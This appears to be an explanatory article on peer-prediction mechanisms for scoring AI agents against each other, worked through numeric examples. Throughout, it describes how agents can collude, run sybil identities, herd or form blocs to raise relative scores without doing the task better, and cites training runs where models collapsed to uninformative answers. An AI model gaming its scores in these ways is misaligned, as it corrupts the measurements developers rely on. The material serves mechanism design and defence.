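# Collusion, Sybils and Herding When AI Agents Are Scored Against Their Peers

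## Scoring agents by comparison with other agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them based on the results. Developers train agents with rewards and rank them with scores. The simplest score compares an agent's answer with ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of what the agents say. When ground truth is missing or the aim is to rank entrants, designers often use a relative score, which also depends on other agents' reports or results. Economists and computer scientists worked out most of the theory of relative scores for human reviewers, forecasters and data labellers, well before language models could do such work. Agents can often raise a relative score by coordinating with or imitating each other, without doing the task any better.

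### Why compare agents with each other

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives four reasons why a designer might have no outcome to check a reviewer's report against. There may be no objective outcome, as with the "quality" of a product. The facts may be private, as when only the owners of a machine know how often it breaks down. The report may itself determine the outcome, since a committee member with a veto can make the decision match their own negative rating. Or the outcome may arrive too late to motivate reviewers.

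AI developers face the same obstacles. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks may have several valid outcomes, and that human review grows more expensive as models' reasoning gets longer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, adds two more areas that are hard to check, law, which requires a qualified practitioner, and long-range planning, where no optimal plan is available for comparison. A model that reasons better than its judge can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is why Qiu, Carroll and Allen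 (2026) turned to comparisons between models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

### Three kinds of relative score

One kind of scoring rewards an agent for matching or predicting its peers. The simplest form is output agreement, in which two agents each earn 1 if they give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces the idea to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players saw the same image and scored when their labels matched. The game was a cheap source of labelled data. Its designers expected cheating, so they drew partners at random for each image and banned some words. A consensus reward applies the same principle to training by rewarding a model for matching the most common answer among several outputs or models. In one experiment in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the researchers sampled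 several solutions to each mathematics problem, kept those whose answers matched the consensus of other models, and trained on them. Peer prediction instead scores a report by how well it predicts another agent's report, so an agent can earn something without matching anyone. Qiu and colleagues use such scores both as a training reward and as a ranking.

A contest instead pays agents for beating their peers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran one from January to April 2026. In it, 173 AI bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, and outside entrants competed for a $50,000 prize pool. Metaculus ranked the bots by "Peer score", which its *Scores FAQ* defines as the average difference between a forecaster's accuracy score and everyone else's on the same question. Events later settle each question, so the contest does have ground truth, and it uses the comparison to rank the entrants.

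Contests are also used in training, where the correct answer often never becomes known. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as travel planning, with a language model as judge. When the judge scored each attempt separately, the scores bunched together in ranges such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, and the judge's random noise was about as large as the differences between attempts. The researchers switched to a knockout tournament among several attempts by the same agent and based the reward on final rank. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) makes a similar case for long-form writing, arguing that comparing two answers is often more reliable than grading one. That seems right about noise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that favours longer answers, since those answers would then tend to win their matches.

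Finally, an agent's reward can depend on a peer's verdict, as when agents review each other's code. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents accept or reject each other's work, and both earn points for each verdict that matches whether the work is actually correct.

Cooperation among the agents hurts different people in each case. Under output agreement, every agent can earn the maximum at once, so none has a reason to complain, and the designer bears the loss. Peer scores on any question sum to zero, so a coalition can gain only if entrants outside it lose. When agents cooperate by approving each other's work, they harm whoever relies on it.

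### Signals, reports and incentives

An agent's prior belief consists of the probabilities it would assign from general knowledge alone, before looking at a particular question. Its signal is whatever it then privately observes or concludes about the question. Its report is what it submits to the mechanism, the rule that turns all the agents' reports into scores or payments. An agent's report may differ from its signal, and most of the theory is about when this happens.

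An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The same mechanism can have both a truthful equilibrium, in which all agents report honestly, and an uninformative one, in which the reports ignore the signals (for example, everybody says "good" whatever they saw).

Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when honesty serves each participant best. In the strong sense, honesty is best whatever the others do, while in the weak sense it is best if the others are honest too, which makes honesty an equilibrium but perhaps one of several. Most guarantees for mechanisms without ground truth are of the weak kind. They also apply to software that has no wishes. Qiu and colleagues explain that, for a model trained on the scores, incentive compatibility means an honest policy is a local optimum, where small departures earn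 less reward and so training does not push the model away. A model that reasons during a task about how to maximise its score faces the same incentives without further training.

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that an agent gets its highest expected score by reporting its true belief. A rule can look sensible without being proper. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. If the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, an honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while an exaggerated 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for 5% and about −0.5 for 30%.

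When ground truth is available, a proper scoring rule makes honest reporting an agent's best strategy whatever other agents do, at least if it cares only about its average score. Lehmann concludes that designers should not use peer comparison to elicit beliefs when they can check the truth. This holds even if they can check only some reports, because the expected payment shrinks in proportion to the chance of a check but honest forecasts still maximise it. In Lehmann's example, at least one of ten scientific studies will be repeated, and a forecaster who does not know which does best by forecasting all ten honestly. Comparing a random sample of reports with ground truth is called a spot check.

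### Collusion, sybils and herding

Collusion means that two or more agents coordinate their reports to raise their scores, which undermines the measurement the designer wants. Reid and colleagues distinguish explicit collusion, in which agents openly communicate about strategy, from tacit collusion, in which they converge without communicating, by observing each other's actions. They use the word to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent, which is the sensible usage for trained models.

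A sybil is one of several identities that a single party runs and presents as independent. Sybils differ from clones, which are copies or near copies of an agent, whether or not anyone enters them to deceive. For example, two companies that deploy the same model are running clones without deceiving anyone.

An agent herds when it reports what others say, or what it expects them to say, instead of its own signal. Miller and colleagues describe a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so if the site pays reviewers for agreeing with each other, the buyer will not report the bad experience. Language models may herd even when they aren't rewarded for agreeing. Reid and colleagues list a "conformity bias", in which models trained to be agreeable move towards an apparent consensus instead of checking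 for themselves.

Collusion, sybil attacks and herding differ in how many parties they require. Collusion takes several parties, who must coordinate their strategies and any of whom might defect. A sybil operator is a single party with no partners to persuade, and it benefits only as long as the designer counts its identities as separate. A herding agent also acts alone, and needs only to guess what the others will report. The remedies therefore differ. Random pairing, as in the image-labelling game, hinders partners who have agreed on a private code but does not prevent herding, and identity checks catch only sybils. A designer who sees only the reports may be unable to tell which problem is present, since each can produce unanimous answers, as can honest agents. Models that share a base model or training history tend to share blind spots, so they may all honestly report the same mistake.

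### An example in which pay for agreement fails

Suppose that two agents judge whether an answer is good or bad. The answer is good with probability 0.9. Each agent sees its quality correctly with probability 0.8, and given the truth, one agent's error makes the other's no more likely. Both see "good" either because the answer is good and both are right, or because it is bad and both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58

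The same arithmetic gives the other combinations.

| | Peer sees "good" | Peer sees "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees "good" | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Agent sees "bad" | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two signals therefore differ with probability 0.32.

An agent that saw "bad" should still think the answer is probably good, with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, because good answers are so common. In this example, an honest agent reports its signal, "bad", rather than its best guess, "good". The designer wants signals because they can be combined. When both agents see "bad", the probability that the answer is bad rises to 0.64. Accepting every answer lets through all the bad ones, which are 10% of the total. Rejecting an answer when both agents honestly report "bad" cuts that to 3.6%, but it also rejects good answers that make up 3.6% of the total.

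Now suppose the designer uses output agreement. An agent that saw "bad" expects its peer to have seen "good" with probability 0.16/0.26 = 0.615. If the peer is honest, the agent therefore earns 0.615 on average by saying "good" and only 0.385 by telling the truth, so it says "good". An agent that saw "good" also does best by saying "good", since its peer saw the same with probability 0.78. The best reply to an honest peer is thus to say "good" regardless of what the agent saw.

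| Agent's strategy | Peer's strategy | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 68% |
| Always "good" | Honest | 74% |
| Always "good" | Always "good" | 100% |
| Always "bad" | Always "bad" | 100% |

The second row is herding, which is rewarded even though the agents haven't coordinated. If the two agents agree to follow the third row, they are colluding, and if one party runs both of them, they are sybils. Either way, the designer receives the same worthless reports. Training would also tend to lead to the third row. The more often the peer says "good" after seeing "bad", the more the agent gains by doing the same, and once both always say "good", an agent that honestly reports "bad" gets no reward.

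*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states the condition that this example breaks. Output agreement is truthful if signals are "self-dominating", meaning that whatever signal an agent has, it thinks its peer is more likely to have that signal than any other. When agents are equally accurate on good and bad answers, as they are here, their accuracy must exceed the share of the more common kind of answer. The condition fails here because the agents' accuracy is 0.8 and the share of good answers is 0.9. If only 70% of answers were good, the same agents would have reason to report honestly if their peer does.

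The scheme can fail even when the mix of cases is balanced. In an example from Miller and colleagues, high-quality and low-quality products are equally common, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of the former and 45% of the latter. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54, and so would hide the bad experience.

Even where the condition holds, agents may not stay honest. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, note that agents under output agreement can always coordinate on a single report and collect the maximum payment. They then ask what happens when agents perceive quality on a continuous scale but may report only "high" or "low". In their main illustration, each signal is a shared quantity plus private noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the designer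 asks agents to report "high" if their signal is above 0.1. An agent that knew only its own label would report it honestly, because its peer would be more likely than not to share it (0.64 for "high" and 0.69 for "low"). But an agent whose signal is 0.11 gives its peer only a 0.48 chance of being above the threshold, and so does better by reporting "low". As such agents switch, the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13 and then 0.16, and the agents just above it switch too, until everyone reports "low" whatever their signal. The only finite equilibrium in this illustration is a threshold of exactly 0, and any small error sets off such a drift.

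Behavior close to "always say good" has appeared in training. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small language model was rewarded for agreement among its own sampled answers to 64 ten-option questions, and it mostly settled on the same letter across questions. This is weaker evidence about separate agents, because all the samples came from one model and training on every question updated the same parameters.

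Lehmann calls output agreement a disguised guessing game. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture will type "lynx", because the partner probably cannot tell one species of lynx from another. In theory, a designer can collect at most common knowledge. In the running example, however, an agent's private signal contains information about its peer. Before looking at the answer, an agent expects its peer to see "bad" with probability 0.26. After seeing "bad" itself, it raises that probability to 0.385. Output agreement does not reward this change, because 0.385 is still less than a half.

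## Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Unlike output agreement, peer prediction bases rewards on how each signal changes an agent's expectations about its peer. If the designer knows how large these changes are, the mechanism can make honesty worthwhile.

### Paying for a forecast of the peer's report

In the method of Miller and colleagues, each agent privately sends its report to the mechanism, which picks another agent as the reference. The mechanism assumes the report is honest and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each signal the reference agent could have seen. In the running example, a report of "bad" gives a probability of 0.615 that the reference agent saw "good" and 0.385 that it saw "bad". A report of "good" gives 0.784 and 0.216. The agent's score is the natural logarithm of the probability calculated for the signal that the reference agent reported. Agents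 never have to state or calculate a probability.

| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports "good" | ln 0.784 = −0.24 | ln 0.216 = −1.53 |
| Agent reports "bad" | ln 0.615 = −0.49 | ln 0.385 = −0.96 |

The payments are negative because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. A designer who wants to avoid fines can add 1.53 to every cell without changing anyone's incentives.

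Honesty is the best reply to an honest peer because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule. The agent's report determines which of two forecasts the mechanism scores, and the honest report selects the one that matches the agent's belief. An agent that saw "bad" expects 0.615 × (−0.49) + 0.385 × (−0.96) = −0.67 from saying "bad" and 0.615 × (−0.24) + 0.385 × (−1.53) = −0.74 from saying "good". An agent that saw "good" expects −0.52 from honesty and −0.59 from lying. Averaged over both signals, each agent in an honest pair scores −0.56.

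Under output agreement, an agent prefers to say "good" if it thinks its peer is more than 50% likely to say "good", and it thinks so whichever signal it saw. The payments in the table raise this threshold to 70.4%, which lies between the agent's belief after seeing "bad" (61.5%) and its belief after seeing "good" (78.4%). Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, prove that with two possible answers the threshold always lies between the two beliefs, provided that the scoring rule has a unique best forecast and each signal makes the same signal in a peer more likely.

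The method therefore assumes much less than output agreement does. It requires only that different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance, and it fails only by coincidence.

The incentive can be weak, though. When its peer is honest, an agent that says "good" every time without examining the answers averages −0.578, only 0.019 less than an agent that examines each answer and reports honestly. Miller and colleagues show that a designer can fix this by multiplying all the payments by a large enough number. Here the multiplier would have to be more than 53 times the agent's cost of examining an answer.

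### Uninformative equilibria can pay more

If both agents always say "good", each earns −0.24, compared with −0.56 for honesty. This is also an equilibrium, since an agent that switched to "bad" would earn −0.49. Always saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, but a worse one for the agents, who each earn −0.96.

No scoring rule removes this problem when the mechanism compares each report with just one other. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain that with two possible answers, any such mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same answer and earns more than by being honest. To make honesty worthwhile, the mechanism must pay more for "good" than for "bad" when the peer says "good", and the reverse when the peer says "bad". It is then an equilibrium for everyone to always say "good", and another for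 everyone to always say "bad". Honest agents sometimes disagree, and they then earn less than they would have by matching the peer. Their average pay is therefore lower than a weighted average of the two payments for agreement, and so lower than the larger of the two.

In one of their examples, customers rate a plumber. The mechanism pays customers $1.54 each if they agree that the work was good, $2.62 each if they agree that it was bad, and nothing if they disagree. The higher payment for the rarer answer makes honesty an equilibrium, in which customers earn about $1.40 on average. But if all the customers say the work was bad regardless of its quality, they earn $2.62 each.

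Kong and colleagues count all the equilibria for two possible answers and find between seven and nine, including some in which agents randomise. The running example has seven. One of the randomised equilibria shows how much misreporting the honest equilibrium can withstand. If the peer says "good" after more than 23% of the "bad" signals it receives, an agent that sees "bad" does better by saying "good" as well. The margin is much smaller in an example from Kong and colleagues, where a restaurant satisfies somewhere between 40% and 80% of its customers, with every rate in that range equally likely. One customer's experience is weak evidence about the next one's, because the chance that the next customer is satisfied is 57% after a bad experience and 62% after a good one. Honesty stops being the best reply once other customers report just 6.4% of their bad experiences as good. This matters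 for agents in training, where a truthful equilibrium is useful only if the agents start close enough to it.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial remedy for groups of at least three. The mechanism subtracts another agent's payment from each agent's own, so that all the payments sum to zero. Incentives stay the same because the subtracted payment is always one that the agent cannot influence. Always saying "good" remains an equilibrium, but it no longer pays the group more than honesty does. Miller and colleagues left open whether part of the group could still profit at the expense of the rest.

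### What the designer has to know

The designer needs to know the share of good answers and the agents' accuracy to fill in the payment table. Suppose the designer believes 70% of answers are good, but the agents know the figure is 90%. The designer's formulas then put the break-even point at 58.8%. An agent that saw "bad" thinks there is a 61.5% chance that its peer saw "good". This is above the break-even point, so the agent reports "good". Honesty is no longer an equilibrium, and the designer cannot tell this from the reports, which are all "good".

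Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings when there are enough of them. They would also let agents report their prior beliefs, preferably before seeing the item, when those beliefs may differ from the designer's. Neither suggestion helps much with a new kind of task on which the agents' accuracy is unknown.

Agents may also have information about their peers that the mechanism doesn't account for. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a review panel who has an opinion about a proposal and also a sense of how the panel's computer scientists will see it. In the running example, an agent that saw "bad" will say "good" if it has some separate reason to think its peer is more than 70.4% likely to say "good". Miller and colleagues prefer to solve this by asking about enough aspects of the item that whatever else the agents notice doesn't help them predict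 each other.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, published a mechanism that does not require the designer to know the prior. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum asks each agent two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the other agents will give each answer? The agents must still share a prior, but the mechanism gets what it needs from their forecasts. The second question is there for a reason. According to Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper, Jurca and Faltings had shown that a mechanism that doesn't know the prior cannot make honesty an equilibrium if it collects only answers. (Mechanisms that compare answers over many questions can get by without forecasts.)

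An agent's score has two parts:

score = log(actual share of its answer ÷ geometric mean of the forecasts for that answer) + α × forecast accuracy

The geometric mean is what results from averaging the logarithms of the forecasts and then undoing the logarithm. Forecast accuracy is a sum over the possible answers:

forecast accuracy = sum of [actual share × log(agent's forecast ÷ actual share)]

A perfect forecast gets an accuracy of zero, and any other forecast gets less. The designer chooses the positive weight α. The first part of the score, usually called the information score, is positive when an answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group forecast.

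Honest agents expect their own answers to be surprisingly common, even when they know they're in the minority, because an agent's own opinion is evidence about how many others share it. In a large group facing the running example, an agent that saw "bad" forecasts that 38.5% of the others will say "bad", while an agent that saw "good" forecasts only 21.6%. The agent that saw "bad" therefore expects the group's average forecast for "bad" to be too low, at about 27%. It expects "good" to be the more popular answer, but less popular than the group forecasts (61.5% against about 71%).

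The actual scores depend on whether the answer under review is good or bad. If a large group is honest, the information scores are:

| True quality | Report | Actual share | Geometric mean forecast | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "good" | 80% | 74.7% | +0.07 |
| Good | "bad" | 20% | 24.3% | −0.19 |
| Bad | "good" | 20% | 64.6% | −1.17 |
| Bad | "bad" | 80% | 34.3% | +0.85 |

An agent that saw "bad" believes there is a 69% chance that the answer is good. If it reports "bad", it expects a score of 0.69 × (−0.19) + 0.31 × 0.85 = 0.13. If it reports "good", it expects −0.31, mainly because of the large loss when most agents thought the answer was bad. An agent that saw "good" expects 0.04 from honesty and −0.17 from lying. In a large group, an agent's answer has almost no effect on its forecast accuracy, so honesty is best overall.

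The honest agents in this example have an average information score of 0.059. In information theory, this number measures how much an agent's signal reveals about the group's answers beyond what one peer's signal reveals. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) uses this interpretation to simplify Prelec's proof. If every agent garbles its signal in the same way before reporting it, the reports can only lose information, so the average information score cannot rise.

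### Why the scores sum to zero

When α is 1, the scores of all the agents sum to zero, whatever they report. Each answer contributes its share times log(share ÷ geometric mean forecast) to the total of the information scores, and its share times log(geometric mean forecast ÷ share) to the total of the accuracy scores. These contributions cancel because averaging the logarithms of individual forecasts gives the logarithm of their geometric mean, which is why the formula uses a geometric mean.

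A group therefore can't raise its total pay by agreeing on what to say. If every agent answers "good" and forecasts that 100% will do so, each gets zero. Under Miller and colleagues' basic method, they would have earned more this way than by answering honestly.

Other weights don't provide this protection. With α at 0.5, all the agents could answer "good" while forecasting that only 1% would. Each would gain log(100), or 4.6, for a surprisingly common answer and lose half that, 2.3, for an inaccurate forecast. An agent acting for itself would abandon the plan, because an accurate forecast would raise its score by 2.3, but one party running all the agents would have no reason to. With α above 1, an honest group scores below zero on average and a unanimous one scores zero.

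But an honest group also averages zero when α is 1, so the total gives a group no reason to prefer honesty to unanimity. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) examines the score as a training reward for a language model, where the group is many sampled responses to one question. If all the responses give the same answer and forecast it with certainty, they all earn the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce and doesn't move the model away from unanimity.

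They also point out that, with two possible answers, the truth serum cannot distinguish honesty from its exact opposite. If every agent reports "good" when it saw "bad" and "bad" when it saw "good", and forecasts accordingly, each earns the same score as it would by being honest. Miller and colleagues' mechanism would detect the swap in the running example because it uses the fact that "good" should be the common signal, which the truth serum is not given. Agents seem unlikely to arrive at this inversion by accident, though. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model that starts out mostly honest would have to pass through mixtures of honesty and inversion, which earn lower information scores than pure honesty or pure inversion.

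A more practical problem is that part of a group can still gain at the expense of the rest, even though the scores total zero. Suppose that 30% of a large group agree always to answer "bad", while the other agents are honest and don't know about the pact. When the answer under review is good, the share of "bad" reports is 44% instead of 20%. The honest agents' forecasts don't allow for this, but the conspirators know their own numbers and can pool their signals, so they forecast 44% exactly. Each conspirator then gains 0.42, and each agent that honestly answered "good" loses 0.33. When the answer is bad, each conspirator gains 0.64. If the conspirators had all been honest, they would have averaged zero.

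This is possible because the conspirators' answers are common and the honest agents did not predict that they would be. If the honest agents knew of the pact and adjusted their forecasts, its answers would be less surprising. Mytsyk and colleagues make the same point about training. If the forecasts assume an honest group, a bloc of responses that side with the user can look surprisingly common and earn a reward.

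### When the group is small or its beliefs differ

The argument for honesty also assumes a common prior. If an agent that saw "bad" believes its peers greatly overestimate how often "bad" occurs, it expects "bad" to be less common than they forecast and has reason to say "good". Samples from a single language model share a prior automatically, as Mytsyk and colleagues note, but agents built on different models may not.

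Prelec's guarantee holds for an infinite group, and for a finite group above a size that depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes give an example in which it fails with three agents. An agent with a "high" signal believes each peer has a 76% chance of having one too. If everyone else is honest, its expected score is −0.45 if it is honest and +0.30 if it reports "low". With so few agents, the "actual share" of an answer comes from a single other report. The mechanism smooths this share to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so it can only be one third or two thirds. Even when the other agent reports "high", the share is below the 76% forecast, so "high" looks surprisingly rare. With the same beliefs and a very large group, honesty has a positive expected score and lying a negative one.

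Their own mechanism, the robust Bayesian truth serum, works for any group of three or more agents when there are two possible answers. It asks the same two questions but never compares an answer with the group's average forecast. To score agent A, it takes agent B's forecast of the share of "good" reports and shifts it up if A answered "good" or down if A answered "bad". The shift equals the distance from B's forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so the result is still a probability. The mechanism then scores both the shifted forecast and A's own forecast against the answer of a third agent, C, and A receives the sum of the two scores.

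Both scores use the quadratic rule, which pays 2y − y² if C says "good" and 1 − y² if C says "bad", where y is the forecast probability of "good". Under this rule, an agent's expected loss from an inaccurate forecast is the squared distance between the forecast and the agent's true belief, so an agent choosing between two wrong forecasts prefers the one closer to its belief. The mechanism depends on this property, which the logarithmic rule lacks.

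Suppose in the running example that A saw "bad" and B saw "good", so B forecasts 0.784. The shift is 0.216, so B's forecast becomes 1 if A answers "good" and 0.568 if A answers "bad". If A knew what B had seen, it would give C a 0.74 chance of having seen "good", because one "good" and one "bad" signal from equally accurate agents cancel out. A does better with "bad" because 0.568 is closer to 0.74 than 1 is. If B saw "bad" too, it forecasts 0.615, which becomes 1 if A answers "good" and 0.231 if A answers "bad". If A knew this, it would give C a 0.416 chance of having seen "good", so "bad" is again closer. "Bad" is the better answer in both cases, so A doesn't need to know what B saw. Averaged over the two cases, A expects 0.76 from this part of the score if it says "bad" and 0.62 if it says "good".

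This works in general because B's forecast reflects only B's signal. A's signal would move that forecast up or down, and an honest report from A moves it in the same direction. Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is strictly best if the others are honest, for any common prior. The scores also stay between 0 and 2, whereas the original serum can impose an unlimited penalty on an agent that forecasts 0% or 100%.

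Scores in the robust version no longer sum to zero. If three agents all answer "good" and forecast 100%, each receives 2, the highest possible score, while honest agents in the running example average 1.59. For groups of at least four, Witkowski and Parkes suggest setting a fixed budget, leaving out one agent at random, scoring the others and giving the excluded agent whatever remains. As long as the agents don't know who will be left out, honesty is still an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives agents more. As with the original serum, this removes the reward for unanimity but doesn't make honesty score higher than unanimity.

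### Picking an answer

A designer can also use agents' answers and their forecasts of others' answers to help decide which answer to believe. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page traces this idea to a 2017 *Nature* paper by Prelec, Seung and McCoy. Their "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that is more common than the group predicted, even if most agents chose another. The page also lists uses of the serum in medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting.

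It can outperform a majority vote when mistakes are common and predictable. In a version of the running example where bad answers are deceptive, 60% of agents see a bad answer as "good", and 90% see a good answer as "good". Good answers still make up 90% of the total. When the answer is bad, the majority wrongly says "good". But the agents, who know that most answers are good, forecast on average that 85% will say "good". "Bad" gets 40% of the reports against a forecast of 15%, so the rule correctly picks "bad". When the answer is good, 90% say "good" against a forecast of 87%, so the rule correctly picks "good".

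The rule depends on honest answers and forecasts but does not pay agents for either. If the agents in this example earned money for matching each other, they would all say "good" and forecast 100%, and their reports would give the rule no useful information.

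## Payments computed over many questions

Miller and colleagues' mechanism requires the designer to know the prior, and the truth serum requires agents to forecast each other's answers. A designer who asks many similar questions needs neither, because the reports show how often each agent gives each answer. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used these frequencies to design a mechanism in which agents gain nothing by always giving the same answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes and extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism.

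### Subtracting chance agreement

Two agents answer overlapping sets of questions, at least three in all. The mechanism picks a question that both answered and pays each agent 1 if they agree on it. It then takes one agent's report on a second question and the other agent's report on a third, and deducts 1 if those two reports match. Because the questions are unrelated, such matches come only from the agents' general habits, so the deduction cancels the agreement that habit produces on the shared question. The agents must not know in advance which questions will be used for the payment and which for the deduction.

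In the running example, honest reports on different questions match with probability 0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.615.

| Agent's strategy | Peer's strategy | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Always "good" | Honest | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Always "good" | Always "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Labels swapped | Honest | 0.32 | 0.385 | −0.065 |
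| Labels swapped | Labels swapped | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |

The mechanism thus rewards the change in expectations that output agreement ignores. An agent that saw "bad" and says "bad" gains on average 0.385 if the question is the shared one and loses 0.26 if it is used for the deduction. If the agent says "good" instead, it gains 0.615 or loses 0.74 in the same two cases.

Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism strongly truthful if two agents earn more by both reporting honestly than by any other pair of strategies, except those in which both relabel the answers in the same way. The researchers don't worry much about relabelling, since agents would have to coordinate and would earn nothing extra.

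With these payments, honesty is also the best reply unless the peer hides all of its "bad" signals, whereas under Miller and colleagues' payments the limit on misreporting is 23%. The payment does shrink in proportion to the share of signals hidden. If the peer always says "good", every strategy earns 0, so constant answers are still an equilibrium, but training that started there would have nothing to reinforce.

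An agent that never examines the answers also earns 0. One payment requires an honest agent to examine at least two answers, so to make the work worthwhile in this example, the designer would have to multiply the payments by about 31 times the cost of examining one answer.

### More than two possible answers

With more options, paying only for exact matches can reward agents for making their reports less precise. Suppose two agents grade essays as poor, fair or good, and each sees these grades 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. For each pair of grades, the table gives how often the pair occurs on the same essay, minus how often it would occur if their signals were independent.

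| | Peer sees "poor" | Peer sees "fair" | Peer sees "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees "poor" | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Agent sees "fair" | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Agent sees "good" | −0.08 | −0.06 | +0.14 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays honest agents the sum of the diagonal, 0.24. If both agents call every fair essay "poor", they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.28.

Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement mechanism removes this gain by counting two reports as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive, so "poor" and "fair" now match. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Honest agents then earn 0.28, the sum of all the positive entries. No strategies can earn more, because the payment is always the sum of some selection of entries, and honest reporting already includes all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. Constant answers earn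 0 because each row and column sums to zero.

However, merging "poor" and "fair" also earns 0.28, because the two grades match the same set of peer reports and the mechanism scores them identically. Shnayder and colleagues therefore claim a weaker property, informed truthfulness, which means that no strategies earn more than joint honesty and that strategies that ignore the signals earn strictly less. They also prove that for some signal distributions no payment table used in this way can be strongly truthful, even if the designer knows the whole distribution.

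The problem was common in a set of 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Exact matching would have been strongly truthful on only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none with four or five, mainly because neighbouring grades tended to occur together. Correlated agreement avoided the merging problem on roughly half of all the questions. These figures assume that the students' reports were reasonably honest.

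The designer needs to know only which entries in the table are positive, not their sizes. With two options, it is enough to know that the agents agree more often than chance. With more options, the designer can estimate the signs from the reports by splitting the questions into two halves and scoring each half with the table estimated from the other. Agents might try to corrupt the table, but Shnayder and colleagues show that even if agents could choose it freely, they could not earn more than honest reports earn under the correct one. The estimated version is only approximately truthful, and the number of questions needed for their guarantee grows with the cube of the number of options.

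### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck start from a more general principle in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They pay each agent the mutual information between its reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other:

mutual information = sum over pairs of answers of [joint frequency × log(joint frequency ÷ frequency if independent)]

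Honest reports in the running example have a mutual information of 0.0135. This is how much a forecaster's average logarithmic score improves when it learns the agent's report on each question. A forecaster who knows only how often the peer says "good" scores −0.573 on average when predicting the peer's reports, and learning the agent's reports raises this to −0.560.

Honesty earns the highest payment because of the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. An agent that distorts its signal without knowing anything else about the peer's report can reduce the information its own report carries about the peer's, but cannot increase it. If an agent in the running example changes half of its "bad" reports to "good", the mutual information falls to 0.0056. The theorem also applies when the peer distorts its own signal, so honesty remains a best reply to any strategy the peer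 follows independently.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) explains that Kong and Schoenebeck allow a family of measures with this property. Correlated agreement uses one of them, half the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the difference table, which again gives 0.065 for the running example.

A payment equal to mutual information is hard to calculate from a limited number of reports. If a payment uses a fixed number of questions, its average is a polynomial in the probabilities of the different report pairs, because the probability of a sequence of reports is a product of those probabilities. Mutual information contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no such payment equals it on average for every distribution. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee is exact only with infinitely many questions.

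Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism approximates the mutual information between agents' reports by learning a scoring function that distinguishes pairs of reports on the same question from pairs on different questions. A poorly learned function can only underestimate the mutual information on average, so agents have no reason to sabotage the learning. The mechanism also handles continuous signals, such as drivers' commute times.

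### The determinant mechanism

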